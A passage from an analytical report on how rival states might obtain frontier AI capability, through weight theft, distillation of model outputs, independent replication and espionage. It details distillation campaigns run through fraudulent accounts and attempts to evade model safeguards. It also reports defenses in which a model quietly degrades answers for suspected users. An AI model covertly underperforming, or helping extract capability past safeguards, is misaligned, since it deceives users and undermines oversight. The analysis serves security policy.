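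The most expensive part is a highly secure data center, which Nevo thinks is unlikely to be built without government support. The government would begin with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. It would then build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars, own them, and operate them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories. The cost is more than ten times the budget of an OC5 operation, although much of the money would presumably buy computing power that somebody would have wanted anyway.

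Government involvement doesn't guarantee security. The US government failed to stop the OPM intruders or Snowden, and was slow to catch Ames. But it has also kept many secrets, and it can vet people and learn about foreign operations in ways that no company can, so the claim that private companies can't reach SL5 alone seems likely to be right. Government involvement would also mean more government control over privately built models, particularly if they ran in government-owned buildings.

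Nevo and the task force both want developers to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately. This avoids slowing research before a model is valuable enough to justify the delay, but someone has to recognize early enough when a model has become that valuable. Anthropic learned how large a leap its Mythos models were in hacking from tests before release, after it had already trained them. If a developer in that position still needed six months to reach SL5, the weights would be on less secure machines during that time. Nevo's pilot sites are partly meant as emergency shelters for such models, but a state that had broken in earlier might already have a copy.

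The standard may also come too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The standard is meant to protect that kind of laboratory. If OpenAI meets its date and the task force reaches its goal only in 2029, the laboratory will operate for up to two years without the security designed for it.

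## Copying capability from a model's outputs

When a company sells access to a model, a rival can train its own model on the model's answers, a method called distillation, without breaking in. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping its best model offline.

Distillation is also an ordinary part of AI development. Companies distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many of this year's leading models were trained with distillation, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The dispute is about companies that distill somebody else's model without permission.

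### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and then picking one. The model that supplies the examples is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, and q(w) is the student's, training reduces this quantity, averaged over every position in the text:

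KL = Σ p(w) × ln[p(w) / q(w)]

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's next-word probabilities is zero only when the two models agree. If the text so far is "Prices", and the teacher gives 60% to "rose", 30% to "fell" and 10% to "held", while the student gives 20%, 40% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.43. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

A customer of a commercial model usually can't do this. The companies that sell access don't reveal the probabilities that the method needs, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The customer gets only text, so the student trains on that, and the quantity to reduce at each position becomes:

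−ln q(the token the teacher wrote)

If the teacher wrote "rose", this is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The average over everything the teacher might have written is about 1.33, which is the 0.43 from before plus 0.90 for the teacher's uncertainty. The student can't change the 0.90, so reducing the 1.33 pushes the student toward the same probabilities as reducing the 0.43. Learning from text is slower, because after 100 samples of this one sentence, the student's estimate of the 60% would still typically be off by about five percentage points.

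Hiding a model's output probabilities makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Hiding the model's reasoning withholds more, because the student model can't be trained on the steps that led to the answer.

### What transfers and what doesn't

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on reasoning written by three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a set of much harder ones.

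| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on the teachers' reasoning raised scores by about 50 points more than training on their answers alone on the easy problems, but by only 1 to 5 points more on the hard ones. Part of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning to set out an answer at all, because the starting score was so low.

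The student model's ability before distillation matters at least as much as the teacher. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), the base version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which is half the size of that Llama, scored 67.25% on GSM8K before any distillation. That is higher than the score of every distilled Llama in the table, although the two teams may have run the test differently.

Some skills don't transfer at all. Most of the distilled students in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) improved, but on some tasks at least one student did worse than before, and a stronger teacher didn't reliably help on those tasks. Lambert likewise says that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. But some students in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of distillation during a model's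 initial training, outscored their teachers. Distillation produces a different model that combines some of the teacher's abilities with its own, whereas stealing the teacher's weights produces a copy.

Anthropic says that a model distilled from another model's outputs does not acquire that model's safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It gave no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

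### What the student's developer still has to supply

A small distillation experiment needs little hardware. Each controlled run in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* used two Nvidia H200 chips. Building a competitor to a frontier model takes much more, because fine-tuning on a teacher model's text comes fairly late in training and a lot of work follows it.

Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The student model has to make these attempts itself. Interconnects points out that generating them takes most of the computing power, and that a rival can't use text from Claude or GPT instead. Anthropic agrees that chips remain a constraint, and argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that limits on chip exports therefore also limit distillation.

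Training a model on another model's outputs takes computing power and expertise, which are not serious obstacles for a major state with data centers and a competent laboratory. A small group would be better off with stolen weights, which need no further training.

### Why a confidentiality catalog has trouble with this

Most confidentiality controls restrict who may see a piece of information. Paying customers are allowed to see a model's answers because the answers are the product. An assessor could therefore confirm that every such control works without learning whether a rival was training on those answers.

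A single request doesn't identify its sender as a distiller. Anthropic's example is a request for a data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that each method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge.

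SP 800-53 partly covers the defenses against this kind of copying, which include checking customers, monitoring their use and limiting their requests. It has controls on verifying users' identities and on watching accounts for unusual activity. The guidance for another control, AC-23 (data mining protection), suggests limiting how many queries a user can make and how often. NIST wrote that guidance with databases in mind, and no baseline includes the control, but a developer could adapt it to a model in an overlay.

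A copying campaign can succeed even if only a small fraction of its exchanges get through. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful attack as one that obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, cyber or biology skills. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or 10,000 about every five minutes. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, 1.5 million would still have gone through.

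A developer's controls also apply only to its own customers. Anthropic reports that some laboratories bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to close than direct attacks. Good controls at one developer can also move the problem to a competitor. When the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, found Anthropic's Fable model too well protected against requests about hacking, it switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model.

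### What the companies have disclosed

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distill their models, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

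Anthropic published the most detailed numbers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

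By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It gave totals for five:

| Laboratory | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
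| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals overstate the amount of training data. Over ten days, for example, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, though it saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

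Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind these figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest, but several companies have reported the same thing. Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China competition in AI and a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to extract capabilities from American models (Toner 2026). It seems very likely that the campaigns happened, but much less certain what they achieved.

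### The advisory of September 8

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation went much further than the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say it makes that development much faster and cheaper.

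Some of the details don't fit together. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve came out later:

| Listed teacher | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
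| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 |

None of these could have helped train the original V3 or R1. A more charitable reading is that the names refer to later versions, since DeepSeek kept reusing them. It released a revised V3 in March 2025, a revised R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and V3.2 could in principle have learned from every model on the list. But Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025, so the dates are wrong on that reading too. Perhaps the agencies merged evidence from several campaigns under DeepSeek's two best-known names. That would not undermine the general accusation, but the list is poor evidence that distillation explains the original R1, the model that first convinced many people that China was catching up. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o predate R1, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time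 of taking reasoning from its models.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model is doubtful for a similar reason. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no impact on K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's outputs somewhere Anthropic couldn't see, but the agencies give no public evidence that it did.

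The list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI releases that model's weights for anyone to use, so Moonshot didn't need to extract anything from it covertly.

China rejects the accusations. When the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that the United States wants to keep access to frontier AI and the competition around it in line with its own interests. Martindale reported that China warned in September of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February. The denials are hard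 to weigh against specific figures, but a critic in Beijing could fairly point to the dates in the advisory.

### How much of China's progress this explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. That inference is weak, since a laboratory can collect a lot of text and gain little from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes across China's AI sector. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

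In February, Lambert roughly estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the equivalent stage of training, so the two companies had collected enough to improve a model meaningfully. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but by July DeepSeek was making about 80 times as many in two weeks.

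Even so, he argued in August that distillation was becoming less important. He thinks it helps most when a laboratory enters a new field and needs good examples to start from, perhaps a million prompts with high-quality answers. The laboratory must then do a lot of its own filtering, further training and reinforcement learning, and these stages account for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, similarly argues that training on a frontier model's text gives an excellent start in reasoning but isn't the main driver of Chinese laboratories' progress, and that losing it wouldn't slow them much.

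The best reply to Lambert and Beren is that starting from a few examples borrowed from a stronger model may save a laboratory months of failed attempts, because reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that almost never produces a success to reward. Distillation also partly makes up for a lack of chips, since the teacher's owner has already paid for the computing power behind each answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one of China's responses to a large and growing shortage of computing power.

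The quality of distilled models is also disputed. In April the White House said that they don't match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gives the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If he is right, defenders can't count on distilled models being inferior. It also suggests that copying doesn't fully explain how capable these models are, because a model that outperforms the one it was distilled from probably owes much of the difference to its own training.

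The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Distillation may have shortened that gap, but nobody knows by how much. On present evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories meaningful time on particular skills, such as using software tools and writing code, but doesn't account for most of what their models can do. That is still enough to support the third premise, that some of a model's capability can reach a rival state without anyone taking its weights.

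### Defenses and who pays for them

Anthropic's main technical defense is to show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which it has done by default since Claude Opus 4. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to shorten and paraphrase many of the notes that Fable 5 writes between steps of a long task.

To measure the defenses' effect, Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts and compared the results. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the defenses clearly reduced how much the student models gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results for biology, but gives no percentages. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. *The Distillation Game* similarly found that students learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something.

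Honest customers and researchers lose the same information. Someone whose AI agent has made a strange decision can no longer read its full reasoning to find out why, and thezvi observes that users get only an impoverished version even of the notes between steps. Some early research on reasoning models relied on the reasoning that Google's Gemini displayed until Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

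Filters that block suspicious requests also have drawbacks. When one is triggered, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never involve such a switch. Most of the sessions that do presumably have nothing to do with distillation, since the filters also cover hacking and biology. The filters also interfere with independent testing. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on one well-known exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and its standing dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures.

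The most troubling defense is the three agencies' recommendation to "subtly alter responses" for customers suspected of distillation. This could work well, because a distiller who doesn't notice will train on bad data. But honest customers flagged by mistake will also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic drew criticism when it announced that Fable 5 would quietly give less effective help with building frontier models, a measure separate from its distillation defenses. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) thought it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions. Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours.

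The surest defense is not to sell access to the model. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access, since the business depends on it.

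## Rebuilding the capability independently

A rival that cannot steal a model or buy access to it can still try to build one as good. This is usually the slowest and most expensive way to acquire a capability, so the third premise depends heavily on how long rebuilding takes.

### Why the second laboratory has an easier job

Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, each takes a month to test, and only one works. A laboratory that tries them in random order will need 5.5 months on average, while a rival that learns which one worked will need one month. Even a rival that learns only that something worked is better off, because it knows the search can succeed and can persuade investors to pay for it.

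Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in May 1954 and John Landy broke again the next month. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came fairly close to reproducing the system within seven months, scoring about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for the original.

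Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, spread even faster. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

Technical details spread as researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies and read what their competitors publish. The leaders also learn from the followers, particularly from those that publish their weights and methods, so this exchange does more to keep followers close than to help them overtake. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes the result as a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and close the gap.

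A laboratory that keeps its best model offline avoids setting off this race, at least until word gets out.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

A follower also benefits from waiting. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year, which they round to three. At a threefold gain a year, the cost after t years is:

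cost today ÷ 3ᵗ

A training run that costs 9 units of computing power today would cost 3 units in a year and 1 unit in two years.

By the same formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 2.1 years to match today's best model if it only waited for methods to improve. Some followers have been much quicker. DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after o1, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about a tenth of the computing power, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek must have made up most of the difference in other ways, such as its own inventions, what it could work out about o1, and perhaps distillation.

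The threefold rate may not apply to every follower. The data stop in 2023, and a laboratory gets the full gain only if it knows the latest methods, some of which the leaders now keep secret. Some methods also save a larger share of the compute on very large training runs, which favors whoever has the most chips.

The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods raise the growth in effective computing power to about fifteenfold a year. If both trends continued for two years, a follower could repeat today's 9-unit training run with 1 unit, but the leader would be training with 225 times today's effective computing power. More efficient training therefore helps a rival reach a particular capability much more than it helps the rival take the lead. A rival that wants a capability such as designing a weapon may not need the lead.

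### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall wasn't significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months. This test is lenient, because it counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in index scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

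The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In its formula, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. By these estimates, GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

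The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own published estimate for V4. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* collected results from tests with mostly private questions, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer measurements for particular skills.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier, April 2026 | 3 to 6 |
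| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning, September 2026 | 7 |
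| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the LessWrong post estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Testing may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

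In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and disputes its finding that the gap is widening, citing an independent index that shows the gap roughly steady. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have deliberately chosen tests that support its finding.

The lag also depends on the skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked third on one general index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing institutes, found that it performed significantly worse at hacking than the newest US models.

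Six to ten months seems the most reasonable estimate of China's current lag behind the best released models. The lag behind the best models in existence is longer, because leading laboratories hold some back. The same lag applies to other countries, because when a trailing developer publishes its model's weights, any government with enough hardware can run the model without training one.

None of these measurements isolates independent replication, because a follower's score doesn't show how much the follower learned from a rival's outputs. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make training several times more efficient. At the rate above, a threefold saving equals a year of general progress, so a laboratory that depended on distillation might trail by a year and a half without it. However, Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi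 K3. If so, the model's lag is close to what independent work would produce.

Cutting off distillation would show which view is closer to the truth, and American companies have recently tightened their defenses against it. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new models from Z.ai and DeepSeek are running late. But the US government restricted access to chips in the same month, so it is hard to measure the effect of the tighter defenses.

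### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

A follower can save more time by learning the leader's methods, including ways of training a model, improving it afterward and running it efficiently. RAND calls these methods algorithmic insights, and its 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is about protecting them. With help from twenty experts, RAND identified 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories as its earlier report on model weights. Six of them are specific to algorithmic insights.

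Model weights are one large file, but an insight may be a few sentences long, with copies in code, documents, messages and the heads of everyone who uses it. Even a valuable insight can be easy to pass on. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to explain over the phone. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence operations and employees who give things away in casual conversation. They also judged several attack vectors feasible even for OC1 attackers, the weakest class, because they exploit carelessness and need little skill.

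A stolen training method can improve every model a state trains from then on, although, unlike stolen weights, it doesn't give the state a model to run. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have made any language model it trained much more useful, but it would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to do so.

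RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each of the five attacker classes. Each level adds measures to the corresponding security level for model weights. The main principle is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that people see only the parts they need and few know the whole. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat program and separated networks. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. A developer might need a government's help with some of these measures.

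Compartmentalization slows research because researchers get ideas from one another. If it slowed a laboratory by 10%, the laboratory would lose more than a month of progress every year. That loss would be worth accepting if the secrecy delayed rivals by six months, but not if it delayed them by only two weeks. Nobody seems to have measured either the slowdown or the delay to rivals at an AI company.

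Even ISL5 can't hide everything. Customers could see that o1 reasoned before it answered, which was enough for other laboratories to know what to try. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but a competitor can still invent it independently. Secrecy therefore works best for methods that outsiders can neither observe nor easily invent, and a developer may not know in advance which those are.

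### Chips as a limit on followers

A developer that knows what to build still needs the computing power to build it. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Most of a laboratory's computing goes to experiments, so a follower with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Even if it understood a rival's new method the day it was released, it would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Epoch AI concludes that neither copying nor cleverness is likely to make up fully for a tenfold shortage of computing.

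China's own chip industry is far behind. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (a scarce component of AI chips) as Huawei, and nearly three times the computing power per gigabyte of it. Together, these give Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much computing power. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

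Many Chinese AI companies have been getting access to advanced chips by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* is similarly pessimistic about the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, which would be little worse than CAISI's estimate from before the rule.

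A shortage across a whole industry doesn't prevent a government from concentrating chips on one project. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieved 30% of that, the Horinger site could perform:

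81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations per day

One Chinese site, Horinger, appears to have enough computing power to repeat a leading American training run from 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Horinger could do a run of that size in about a month. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶, would take about eight months. Bad software could easily double these times, and they exclude the experiments that come before a final run.

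The chip shortage is therefore a strong reason to doubt that China will soon overtake the United States, but a much weaker reason to think China can't reproduce a capability that is a year or two old. Few smaller states have a site like Horinger or a laboratory that could use it, so they are more likely to depend on weights that somebody else has published or stolen.

Followers may also lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and find hard to write down. An engineer who has rescued several failing training runs may recognize the next failure early, while a newcomer with the same instructions wastes weeks on it. Followers can gain that skill by hiring the engineer, but not by stealing a document.

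### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful test of how much time stolen know-how saves. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, a close copy of an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described to Soviet intelligence.

Historians generally think the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb without its spies. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it would probably have done so in 1951 or 1952. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved at least 18 months. On these estimates, the Soviet Union would have needed about five and a half to seven years to catch up, and espionage reduced that to four. In 1951 Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which shows they were capable of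 original work.

Stealing information about the atomic bomb saved the Soviet Union less time than it could have, partly because the country was short of uranium. The historian Alex Wellerstein has argued that the supply of bomb material, rather than knowledge of the design, determined how fast the project moved. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, also distrusted the stolen information and had his scientists check much of it themselves.

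Britain's experience suggests that tacit knowledge and industrial capacity matter too. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, yet Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and took almost six years to reach its first test. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) cite the slow progress of later nuclear programs as evidence that a design on paper isn't enough to build a bomb.

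Fuchs gave the Soviets a blueprint, so his case is a good parallel for the theft of algorithmic insights but a poor one for the theft of weights. A state that steals weights gets a finished model and can skip most of the infrastructure needed to produce it. Developers trying to catch up in AI can also often buy access to the model they want to match, which Soviet physicists could not do with the bomb.

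American intelligence badly misjudged Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union had eased its uranium shortage with ore from Central Europe and Central Asia. China could similarly ease its chip shortage as its own production grows. Today's measurements of China's AI lag would give little warning of this, because they cover only released models.

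## Adversarial testing as evidence of security

A company can test its security by paying skilled people to attack it and seeing how far they get. This shows whether attackers can get past its controls, while a compliance assessment checks whether the controls on a list are in place. A successful attack is better evidence than any certificate because it proves that a way in exists. The test proves much less if the attack fails, particularly about whether the company could keep out a state with more skill, money and time than the testers.

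### From scanning to threat-led tests

| Kind of test | Who does it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software, often daily | Known flaws and missing updates |
| Penetration test | Hired testers who examine an agreed system | Usable flaws in that system, including some nobody had listed |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who follows the rules, for a reward per flaw | Whatever the volunteers choose to look for |
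| Red-teaming | A team with a goal, such as reaching the weights, usually without warning the defenders | Whether small weaknesses add up to a way in, and whether anyone notices |
| Threat-led test | A red team that imitates the attackers most likely to target the organization | Whether those attackers' methods would work |

AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean attempts to make a model misbehave, which have little to do with the security of its weights. OpenAI runs a separate bounty program for safety problems, which accepts reports of serious misuse even when they involve no security flaw (OpenAI, 2026).

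### Testing within SP 800-53

Critics of compliance sometimes present red-teaming as the alternative to SP 800-53, but the catalog contains it. Control CA-8 is penetration testing, and its enhancements cover independent testers, red-team exercises and attempts to get into buildings. NIST's baselines require only some of these:

| Measure | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
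| Penetration testing (CA-8) | No | No | Yes |
| Independent testers (CA-8(1)) | No | No | Yes |
| Red-team exercises (CA-8(2)) | No | No | No |
| Testing of buildings (CA-8(3)) | No | No | No |

A developer can therefore meet the high baseline without a red-team exercise. FedRAMP adds red-team exercises to its own moderate and high baselines. NIST's planned overlays for AI start from the moderate baseline, so unless the overlay for developers adds CA-8, a company could follow it without doing even a penetration test.

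CA-8 also lets the organization decide how often to test and which systems to include, so a developer could test its public website every year and never test the cluster that holds the weights. The control doesn't require the testers to fail, either. A developer whose testers copied everything would need to schedule repairs, but it would still have carried out the required test.

### How a threat-led test runs

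UK regulators have run threat-led tests of banks and other important financial firms since 2014 under a program called CBEST, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A regulator asks a firm to take the test, and the firm hires two specialist companies. The first works out who might attack the firm and how, using public information about the firm and intelligence on real attackers. It then writes attack scenarios, which must be plausible and would severely affect the firm's important services.

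The second company attacks the firm's live systems, basing its attacks on those scenarios. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the regulators also learn whether the defenders notice. If the testers get stuck, this group can let them past one barrier to try the next. Afterward, the testers report how they got in and how far they went. The firm then plans its repairs, and the regulators monitor them. The public gets only a summary that names no firms.

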